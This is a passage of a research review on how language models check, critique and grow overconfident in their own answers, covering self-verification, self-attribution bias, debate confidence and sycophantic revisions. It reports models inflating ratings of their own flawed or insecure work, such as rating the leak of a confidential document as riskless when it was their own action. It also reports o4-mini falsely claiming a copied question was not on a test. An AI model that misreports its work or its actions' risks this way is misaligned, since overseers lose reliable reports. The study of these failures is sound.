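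Weak checkers approve even more readily. *Hard2Verify*, a 2025 test, collected 200 solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, and experts marked each of their 1,860 steps as right or wrong. Its scores for Llama 3.3 70B imply that the model accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. The model's approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which is almost no evidence that a step is right. GPT-5 was the best checker, with an average of 87% across the two rates. GPT-5 and the open gpt-oss models also checked better when they reasoned for longer, so models can catch some of the mistakes they miss in a quick check.

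### Why strong models gain little from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much a checker helps by its verifier gain:

gain = P(right | accepted) − P(right)

An endorsement justifies raising the probability that the answer is right by this amount, which would be about 6 points for Gemma on TriviaQA. The same amount is also an estimate of the benefit of sampling new answers until the checker accepts one. This estimate assumes that the model will sometimes produce a right answer. If the model has a firm misconception, it may never do so, and more attempts only give the checker more chances to accept the same mistake.

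Models gained least when they checked their own answers, more when they checked those of related models, and most when they checked those of models from other families. Lu and colleagues then measured how similar different models' solutions were, and found that a checker accepted another model's wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more alike. They interpret this as a bias toward familiar reasoning. Shared gaps in knowledge would produce the same correlation, since a checker that makes the same mistake as another model will accept it as correct. The analysis also left out models checking themselves, so applying it to self-verification is an extrapolation.

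More accurate models did not gain more from checking their own answers, and they were more likely to accept their own mistakes. The reasoning families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the remaining mistakes would mostly be ones the models had already missed in a check, and they would probably miss them again in another check of the same kind.

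The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of four families that differ in many other ways. Differences in starting accuracy may be a simpler explanation for some of the pattern. A model that gets 90% of its answers right can't gain more than 10 points from any checker. When a strong model checks other families, it is often checking weaker models, which have more room to improve. Comparing models with equal starting accuracy would show how much of the difference is due to similarity.

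### Checks that gather new evidence

Terminal agents are models that work by typing commands into a computer, so they can not only reread their answers but also test a program by running it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten such agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 computing tasks. The researchers used other models to find the point where each agent first had a complete solution and to record what its later checks found. They then rebuilt that solution and ran the official tests, which the agent had not seen.

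The agents checked their work in more than 99% of cases. They accepted 90% of the correct solutions and found a fault in 61% of the incorrect ones. When they reported a fault, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when they reported none, it was right only 52% of the time.

A pass is therefore stronger evidence here than Gemma's endorsement was, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 instead of 1.44. But a solution that passes is still only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, because the other rates imply that only about a third of the first solutions were right. When the task is hard, a verdict can be informative and still not justify much confidence. Running a program produces evidence that rereading can't, but the agent usually decides what to test. If it has misunderstood the task, it can write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and a wrong solution can pass them.

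The agents' work after their first solution raised their accuracy by 25 points on average, far more than Gemma's 3.7. They repaired 49% of the faults they found, and the agents that repaired more of them also did better overall. Luo and colleagues measured whole sequences of testing and repair, so we can't tell how much a single verdict contributes to the gain. Still, their results show that checking can help an agent even when the final "all tests pass" is weak evidence that the work is correct.

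## Why models favour answers they have already given

A model may approve its own wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge to recognise the mistake. Gemma endorsed 68% of its wrong trivia answers, and it might have endorsed many of them whoever had written them. But some approval has nothing to do with missing knowledge. A model can judge an answer more favourably because it has been shown the answer, because the answer appears as its own work, or because it has defended the answer at length. Each of these can cause entrenchment, in which reflecting on a wrong answer, or just seeing it, makes the model more confident in it or more resistant to changing it.

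### Showing or hiding the first answer

People usually remember what they have just said, so psychologists can't easily test how someone would choose without knowing her first answer. A language model has no access to its first answer unless the input includes it, so researchers can easily test it with and without that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. Gemma got about 76% right. They then asked for a final choice in a second prompt, which either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also included advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out.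 The researchers had invented the other model, so they could set its advice and accuracy as they liked.

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. These averages include the trials with advice. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and the averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time.

A model with no new information has no reason to switch answers, so never changing a visible answer is hard to fault. But seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence, which is harder to defend. The researchers read that confidence from Gemma's recalibrated token probabilities and compared it with that of an ideal observer, who would update only on the advice. With no advice, Gemma's confidence was on average almost exactly right when its answer was hidden and 0.21 too high when it was visible. Seeing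 the answer gave Gemma no new information about Ban Pa Sak, because its own probabilities had produced that answer.

Kumaran and colleagues don't report the rise in confidence separately for right and wrong answers, but the gap between the two probably shrank. If average confidence started near Gemma's accuracy of 76%, a rise of 0.21 took it to about 0.97, so most answers must have ended up close to certainty. Low-confidence answers are wrong more often, and they had more room to rise. An answer that started at 0.6 could gain up to 0.4, while one that started at 0.95 could gain at most 0.05. The answers may have kept the same order of confidence, but a low score would no longer have marked the doubtful ones.

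The researchers tested two simpler explanations. The first was that Gemma copied the visible answer without rereading the question. They asked which of two numbers was even and showed Gemma the wrong choice as its own. Gemma changed this answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real, correct answer. The second explanation was that text in the prompt outweighs anything Gemma has to recall from training. The bias persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. Gemma changed 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

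In a further test, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, so it was no more likely to keep an answer it could see. Visibility therefore seems to matter only when the answer is presented as the model's own.

These confidences came from token probabilities, but there is reason to expect the same of stated confidence. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. When he added an activation pattern specific to stated confidence in Gemma 4 31B, it shifted the model's later choice between giving its answer and withholding it. Anything that makes a model more committed to an answer is therefore likely to raise its stated confidence.

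### Overreacting to disagreement

The same experiments uncovered an opposite bias. Let *p* be Gemma's confidence in its first answer and *r* the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees on a two-option question, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the first answer is right as

P = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

If Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. A drop of that size would leave it at 37%, and it would switch answers. Agreement moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

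By the same rule, P falls below one half only when *p* is lower than *r*, so the model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence below which Gemma should switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually deferred to the adviser when its own confidence was 0.77 or lower, even if the adviser was right only half the time on two-option questions, which is no better than chance.

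One possible cause is training on human preferences, which may reward models for deferring to others. But Kumaran and colleagues point out that a general tendency to please should make a model overreact to agreement as well as to disagreement, and Gemma barely overreacted to agreement.

The two biases shift confidence in opposite directions. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence was 0.30 too low with its answer hidden but only 0.09 too high with it visible. Hiding the answer to prevent favouritism therefore leaves the model more exposed to bad advice. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible.

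### Whose answer it is

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the work under review the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The official tests for each bug determined whether the patch was correct. The researchers compared ratings made in three settings: in a new conversation with the patch in the user's message, after the patch appeared as the model's own previous turn, and in the same reply in which the model wrote the patch.

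In a new conversation, the model's ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same reply that contained it. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, the opposite of what a useful review should do. An AUROC of 0.99 is far higher than models usually achieve when they check finished work, so these patches may have been unusually easy to judge, and the drop is more informative than the starting level.

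Missing knowledge can't explain the drop, because the same model could judge the same patches in a new conversation. The drop also disappeared when a model rated another model's patches, and AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the researchers presented the patch as the rater's own work. A developer who tests a checker only on stored examples from other sources could therefore miss the problem.

Telling a model who wrote the patch made little difference. In a new conversation, average risk ratings for insecure code typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt credited the model itself, another model or nobody. Whether the code appeared in the model's own turn did matter. This seems to conflict with the latitude experiment, where crediting the answer to another model removed the bias. But that experiment may have changed the answer's position as well as the wording, by placing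 it outside Gemma's own turn.

The bias also affected judgments of safety. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code with a security flaw when it appeared as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. All these tasks were short, so it is unclear how the bias would change when an agent works for hours. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar bias grew when agents saw themselves as in control and may be weaker in larger models.

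### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one version the user's message contained it, and in the other it stood at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the simplest example, the text claims that 1 + 1 is 3. The model objects when the user writes this, but when the claim is in its own reply, it just ends its turn. Tsui measured the difference as

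blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 28% of the time when the error is in its own reply, its success rate is 65% lower in the second case. This relative drop, called the blind spot, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left uncorrected in their own replies.

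Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary training sets he examined, the typical example contained no words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", compared with 30 to 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

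Tsui acknowledges that the experiment doesn't isolate authorship. An error in the user's message comes before a new reply, while an error in the model's own text comes partway through one. The model may have learned to end a reply after "The answer is 3" rather than to favour its own answer. If so, "Wait" would work by making the reply unlikely to end there. Every test item also contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. By Lee's rule, those losses could matter more than the corrections gained.

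The blind spot is also much smaller for natural mistakes. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower limit on the mistakes they could have caught, since a model may know enough to correct an error and still miss it wherever it appears.

### Arguments that accumulate

Reflection usually adds text, and much of it may support the answer the model already has. Researchers can use debates to study how this affects confidence without needing to know the truth. Exactly one side wins, so if both sides are well calibrated, their confidence in winning must average 50%.

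Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions. In each debate, both sides gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, and before seeing its opponent's speech for that round, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%.

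High confidence might be reasonable if a model is better than its opponent, so the researchers also had models debate identical copies of themselves. Confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

When a model in these debates first states its confidence, it has read one speech of its own and none by its opponent. The second time, it has read two of its own and one by its opponent, and the last time, three and two. Its own share of the text falls from 100% to 60% while its confidence rises, so the rise can't be due to the text becoming more one-sided. The amount of argument the model has written for its own side may matter more. Asking models to consider why their opponent could win reduced the rise to about 3 points, which is consistent with this explanation. But the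 model wrote all the speeches supporting its side, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from the accumulated argument and how much from having written it. A model's estimate of its chance of winning also isn't the same as its confidence that a claim is true, and a model told to argue one side may overstate its confidence as part of the role.

Evidence from repeated self-review is weaker. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), two small models answered multiple-choice questions, wrote feedback on their answers and revised them over several rounds. The researchers measured confidence from token probabilities and report that expected calibration error (ECE) rose steadily over the rounds. Their detailed results are more mixed. ECE tended to be lower when models reasoned step by step, and fine-tuning lowered it in one model. ECE can also rise without a rise in confidence.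 Llama 2's accuracy generally fell over the rounds, which would have widened the gap between its confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence had stayed the same.

The reported ECE values are also extreme. They stayed below 0.7 for Llama 2 and were higher for the other model, a small Llama trained on reasoning by DeepSeek's R1. An overconfident model can reach 0.7 only if at least 70% of its answers are wrong, because its confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its error rate. Guessing among four options gives 75% wrong answers, so any model with an ECE near 0.7 was answering little better than chance, and its calibration is weak evidence about stronger models. The advice to recalibrate once, after all the revisions, is more believable. This gave the lowest ECE, and a correction made beforehand no longer fits once the answers and confidences have changed.

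A model can also appear to understand its mistake in a written reflection and still repeat it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer, like the puzzle about a bat and ball that cost $1.10 together. The models had to avoid copying known questions from a psychological test. When a question failed, the model was told so, explained why, wrote itself some advice and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85.4% of the failed second attempts had the same kind of fault as before, compared with 74.7% expected by chance. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini noted that it mustn't copy questions from the test, then chose a well-known one and claimed it wasn't on the test. It did the same on the next attempt.

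Weatherhead and colleagues found that models that tried again without advice repeated the fault in 88.8% of failed attempts, slightly more often than models that had written themselves advice (84% to 85%). The researchers warn that reflection may entrench faults by rehearsing them, but the advice doesn't seem to have caused the repetition here. It did little to prevent it, however, and someone who read only the advice could easily believe that the model had understood its mistake.

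### When keeping an answer is reasonable

A good reply to much of this evidence is that most first answers are right, at least on the questions people usually give to models, so a model that rarely changes its answer is usually right to keep it. The checks in a reasoning model's chain of thought mostly confirm its first answer for the same reason. By Lee's rule, the more often a model is right at first, the smaller the share of right answers it can abandon without lowering its overall accuracy.

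An earlier answer can itself be evidence. If a reasoning model solved a hard problem through long reasoning and is later given only its answer, it should give that answer more weight than a quick second impression. But Gemma answered the latitude questions without any reasoning, so it could have produced everything in its first answer again.

The reply justifies keeping an answer, but not growing more confident in it without new evidence. Someone who knows that defending her view will raise her confidence from 64% to 75% should either be 75% confident already or discount the rise when it comes. New evidence can raise or lower a rational person's confidence, but she can't expect it to do either on average. In probability theory, this makes her confidence a martingale.

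*Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a test that needs no correct answers. It compares a model's belief that a claim is true before reasoning, b_0, with its belief afterwards, b_1, over many claims, and fits a line to the changes:

b_1 − b_0 = α + β·b_0 + error

A positive β means that the model's starting belief predicts which way it will move. For example, β is 0.33 if the model becomes more extreme in whichever direction it started, moving from 80% to 90% on claims it leaned towards and from 20% to 10% on claims it leaned against.

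The score can mislead in both directions. If every belief rises by 10 points, β is zero and the bias shows up only in α. β can also be high when a model starts out too cautious and reasoning corrects it. Suppose a model states 70% for claims that are true 90% of the time and 30% for claims that are true 10% of the time, and reasoning then moves its estimates to 90% and 10%. Its β is 1, although every revision was an improvement. To distinguish this from entrenchment, researchers need questions with known answers, so that they can check whether confidence also rose in wrong answers.

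A model that persists reasonably should also respond to the strength of the evidence against its answer. Gemma partly did this. When it could see its first answer, it changed that answer less often overall, but it still changed it more often when the adviser was more accurate. A model should also yield more readily when it is less confident. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that started with lower confidence were more likely to yield to repeated persuasion. The same study suggests that commitment doesn't always harden a model's position. Asking models to state their confidence with each answer made them less resistant on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

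*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a user who objects may have found a real flaw. It describes an earlier rule that keeps answers given with high confidence and re-checks the rest. The effect of such a rule depends on when confidence is measured. Before Gemma saw its own answer to a latitude question, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.88. Afterwards, its average confidence was probably near 0.97, so a threshold of 0.9 would have kept most of its answers without re-checking them.

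## Asking the model to find faults in its answer

If models favor answers they have already given, asking them to find faults might counteract that bias. But the request isn't evidence that the answer has faults, so it may lower a model's confidence in everything it has written, including the parts that are correct.

### Fault-finding by coding agents

Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote patches, and the benchmark's tests determined which worked. A second agent running the same model then read the task and the patch, explored the changed code, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It could read files but not run the code.

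In the fault-finding version, the researchers prompted the reviewing agent to find problems, such as edge cases and failure modes, and to report them before giving its estimate. They also had agents estimate the chance of success before any patch existed, using only the task and the original code.

| Model and share of patches that worked | When it gave its estimate | Average confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
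|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | Ordinary review | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | Fault-finding review | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Ordinary review | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | Fault-finding review | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
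| | Ordinary review | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | Fault-finding review | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

After an ordinary review, each model's average confidence was more than twice its success rate. Asking the models to find faults lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for all three. To see why, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much confidence fell on patches that worked with how much it fell on patches that failed.

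For GPT, the two drops were almost the same, 0.11 and 0.12, so fault-finding produced a uniform shift. The researchers then recalibrated the confidence from GPT's ordinary reviews with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to the observed rate of success. This gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for fault-finding. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the AUROC was only 0.58. Stated confidence barely separated successful patches from failed ones, so the curve probably gave most patches a confidence near 35%. Still, the result shows that anyone with a record of GPT's past results could have had better calibration without the critique.

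For the other two models, confidence fell more on patches that failed than on patches that worked. Gemini's fell by 0.18 on failures and 0.05 on working patches, and Claude's by 0.16 and 0.08. Their AUROCs also rose. A larger drop on failures is the desired result, but neither model's difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), and Gemini's figure for working patches is based on only 22 patches.

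In one of the researchers' examples, a critique found a good reason to lower confidence in a patch that later failed. The task was to make a new identifier appear in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches, and the ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in the patch. The fault-finding reviewer read further, noticed that the function that prepares the output leaves the field out, and was only 25% confident.

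That reviewer found its evidence by reading more code, and fault-finding agents generally took more steps: 23.4 per patch, compared with 12.7 for ordinary reviewers. They also cost about twice as much. Some of the gain for Claude and Gemini may come from the longer search rather than the instruction to be critical. A comparison with ordinary reviewers that took the same number of steps would have separated the two effects.

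The improved estimates were still poor. Always stating the model's success rate, without looking at the patches, would have given a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, better than fault-finding achieved for any of them. Across the models, the share of failed patches that got a confidence of at least 0.7 fell from 72% to 45%, so a user who accepted patches at that threshold would still have accepted nearly half of the failures.

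Favoritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain this overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both may have rated GPT's patches higher because they were better.

### Estimates made before and during the work

In all three models, the estimate before the work had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review after it, even though the reviewer had strictly more information. The differences are small and the uncertainty is large. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before the work (95% interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after it (0.42 to 0.67).

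Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success because it needed the exact name of an internal setting and had nowhere to look it up. The reviewer saw a patch that filled in a name, found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance. The original reason for doubt still applied, and the patch failed.

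An estimate made before the work can only rank tasks by difficulty, as Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe does. That is enough for a good AUROC when each task has one attempt, as in this study, but only a review could distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

Other evidence favors asking for confidence after the model has an answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after solving a problem. In most subjects, the later confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79, though gains on factual recall were modest. The two studies' results may differ because working through a mathematical problem produces evidence about the answer, such as a step that fails. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had to judge a finished patch they couldn't run.

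An agent's confidence can also fall during a task without getting better at separating successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues showed agents partial records of the work at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. From the first point to the last, GPT's average confidence fell from 67% to 47% and its ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate, and it fell slightly more on attempts that went on to succeed (46 percentage points) than on those that failed (38 points).

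### Three levels of severity

Mei and colleagues used three review prompts that differed in how critical they were. The mildest was neutral, whereas the two stricter ones told the second instance to "identify the flaws", which implies that there are some. They used GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, the datasets on which the models had been worst calibrated.

The mild prompt slightly raised the average ECE across the three models. It moved some answers from low confidence to between 85% and 100%, and calibration got worse on SimpleQA. The two stricter prompts lowered average ECE. Calibration improved most on SimpleQA for o3-mini and R1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise in confidence hurt its calibration mainly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA.

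The effect of the strictest prompt also depended on how hard the questions were. It lowered average ECE on SimpleQA, where every model got fewer than 40% of the questions right, and raised it slightly on the easier StrategyQA. Lowering confidence by the same amount on every answer would produce this pattern. For example, criticism might lower a model's stated confidence from 90% to 75% on every answer. The gap between confidence and accuracy would then shrink from 50 points to 35 if 40% of the answers were right, but grow from 5 points to 10 if 85% were right.

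The pattern doesn't prove the shift was uniform, because a reviewer could also have found real flaws in the answers to hard questions. For example, one SimpleQA question asks how many original artworks the Society of Illustrators showed at its first annual exhibition. If the reviewer can see that the first instance guessed the number, it has good reason to lower its confidence in the answer, even if it can't produce the correct number itself. But we can't tell from calibration scores alone how much of the improvement came from cases like this.

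Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident when Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs, so Anthropic's models don't always respond to this kind of request in the same way. The two experiments used different models, tasks and prompts, so we can't tell which difference reversed the effect. A developer who wants criticism to lower confidence therefore has to test that on the model they are using.

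### Repeated self-critique

*CritiCal* tested whether more rounds of criticism help more than one by having four models criticize their answers five times on six sets of questions. In each round, the model saw everything it had written in earlier rounds and could revise both its answer and its confidence.

Over the rounds, average ECE rose and AUROC fell on factual questions, while both improved slightly on mathematics. These averages combine models whose confidence moved in opposite directions. Llama became less confident with each round and Qwen more confident, although the prompt told both to lower their percentage if unsure. The two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama and R1-Distill-Qwen, mostly kept steadier confidences. Repeating the critique seems to have amplified whatever tendency a model already had, which we would not expect if each round had uncovered new faults.

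The study also compared self-critique with just asking the model for its confidence, using Qwen2.5-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen. Self-critique raised ECE for both models on all three sets of questions, by between 0.001 and 0.043. AUROC changed by less than 0.02 in either direction. Both models have only 7 billion parameters and may be too weak to find their own mistakes, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models.

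### When a user complains

Criticism can also come from outside the model, and it may convey only that someone is unhappy. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, from October 2026, had five Gemini models judge whether a patch met each requirement of a task. The user then complained without naming a failing case. The models' confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the patch met the requirement, though the strongest models lost more confidence when it did.

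A model can reasonably lose confidence in every part of its answer after a complaint. Suppose users complain about 40% of faulty work and 10% of sound work. A complaint should divide the odds that any part is right by four, which lowers a confidence of 90% to 69% and one of 60% to 27%. The parts keep the same order of confidence, because a bare complaint doesn't indicate which part is wrong. But in the experiment, the complaint came whether or not the patch met the requirement, so it should not have changed the models' confidence. The models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement was met.

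As a remedy, the study has the agent write a private list of its main claims before it reads the user's message. Each entry gives a claim, the agent's confidence in it, and the evidence for it, such as a passing test. If the user makes a vague complaint about a strong claim, the agent keeps its work and asks which case failed. It checks any specific complaint. With the list, the models reversed only one of 6,130 correct judgments.

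In a test on finished reports and calculations, mistaken complaints led the models to spoil 55% of sound drafts. This fell to 12% when the models listed their claims before reading the complaint, but only to 45% when they wrote the list afterward. Apparently, a model that has read a complaint concedes the point by listing weaker claims. With the list, the models still fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts when the user pointed out a real error, compared with 24 without it.

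A simpler instruction, to stand firm unless the user gives new evidence, gets much of the same benefit. The researchers tested it on hard exam questions where half of the users' hints were wrong. They scored each model by averaging the share of bad hints it resisted and the share of good hints it accepted. Four models scored 57% to 72% without any remedy and 62% to 79% with this instruction. The list of claims added at most another three points.

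In another version, which needs no user, the model drafts an answer, lists two to four claims that must all be true for the answer to be right, and re-checks the weakest. It then multiplies its confidences in the claims to get its confidence in the answer. For example, confidences of 80%, 75% and 80% give 48%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, improved its Brier score from 0.438 to 0.344, and its accuracy rose by one point.

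Much of that improvement could come simply from lowering the model's confidence. Multiplying several probabilities below one gives a smaller number than any of them, and the prompt also limits confidence to 80% if a claim is unverified. A model that gets 46% of its answers right and always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.49. If it always states 80% instead, its score improves to 0.36, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Checking the weakest claim may well help, but a fair test would compare it with a simple cap on confidence.

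### Rating rival answers

We can also ask a model how plausible the alternatives to its answer are, which doesn't presuppose that the answer has a fault. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have the model generate rival answers and rate each one without seeing the others. They argue that a model that knows little about a subject is suggestible, so it finds almost any claim it is shown plausible. It might give 60% both to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

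Since only one rival can be true, the confidences should add up to no more than one. If they add up to more, the method scales them down:

adjusted confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ w(c)·f(c))

Here f(c₀) is the confidence in the original answer, f(c) is the confidence in a rival, and w(c) is a weight that shrinks if the rival repeats another rival or doesn't contradict the original. Suppose a model is 80% confident that Monroe was the third president, 70% confident that Jefferson was, and 50% confident that Madison was. These add up to 200%, so its confidence in Monroe is halved to 40%. If it had given Jefferson and Madison 10% each, the sum would be 100% and Monroe would stay at 80%.

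This can produce a differential shift because models tend to accept more rivals when they are wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had the small model Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, and the ratings had a higher total on average for the questions it had answered wrongly. On TriviaQA, the adjustment raised the AUROC of four small open models by 0.02 to 0.09. ECE also fell in all four, but this is weaker evidence because the adjustment can only lower confidence, which would reduce ECE in most overconfident models even if the rivals were uninformative.

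The rivals have to be real alternatives. Without the weights, "Thomas Jefferson" and "President Jefferson" would count as two rivals and lower the confidence in a correct answer. When the weights were removed, Qwen3-8B's AUROC fell to 0.778, below the 0.817 it had with no adjustment.

The method also works less well without access to token probabilities. When GPT-4.1 answered SimpleQA questions, its adjusted confidence had an AUROC of 0.729 with that access and 0.607 without it. Sampling repeated answers and measuring their agreement gave 0.750. Comparing an answer with rivals also can't reveal a firm misconception. If a model is sure of Monroe, it will assign almost no confidence to the rival answers, and its confidence in Monroe will stay the same.

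### What makes criticism informative

The likelihood ratio of a critic's rejection is the critic's rejection rate for faulty work divided by its rejection rate for sound work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models review short programs. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had older models review GPT-5.4's patches to real software. The critics in both studies judged work by others, which removes any bias towards their own answers. The rejection rates in the two studies give very different likelihood ratios.

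| Critic and evidence | Rejected faulty work | Rejected sound work | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag, verdict only | 99.0% | 3.7% | 27 |
| Farrag, verdict with explanation and fix | 99.2% | 5.9% | 17 |
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with a list of possible omissions | 91% | 86% | 1.1 |
| Guo and colleagues, automatic checks followed by a reviewer | 76% | 66% | 1.2 |

GPT-4.1 also rejected 86% of the good patches, so its 91% is less impressive than it looks. Another model had organized the evidence for it and included unchecked suggestions of what might be missing, which gave GPT-4.1 something to object to in almost every patch. When Guo and colleagues gave it the results of the official tests instead, it correctly classified all 122 patches in a separate set. That result is an upper limit, since those tests also define which patches are correct, but it shows that GPT-4.1 could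 make the right decision once it had a decisive check.

One of their examples shows the kind of fault such a check has to catch. A patch was supposed to make a program reject any value other than True or False, and it tested whether the value was in the list (True, False). This looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the program still accepts 1. A critic can expose the fault by running the patch with the number 1, which a correct patch would reject. Writing that the patch "may miss edge cases" doesn't show whether it is faulty, because a critic could say the same of any patch.

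Asking a model for more detailed criticism can bias it towards finding fault. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warned that elaborate prompts can make models more critical of correct code. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that asking for an explanation and a fix biased models towards assuming the code was defective. Its remedy was to have the model list what the code must do and then check the code against each item, so that the requirements determine what counts as a fault.

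Farrag found a smaller effect in newer models. Asking for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict at first appeared to raise the rate of false rejections by 5.4 percentage points. But some of the programs labeled correct had real defects that the benchmark's tests had missed, and with corrected labels the increase was about two points. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, 75% of rejections are right when the model gives only a verdict, compared with 65% when it also gives an explanation and a fix.

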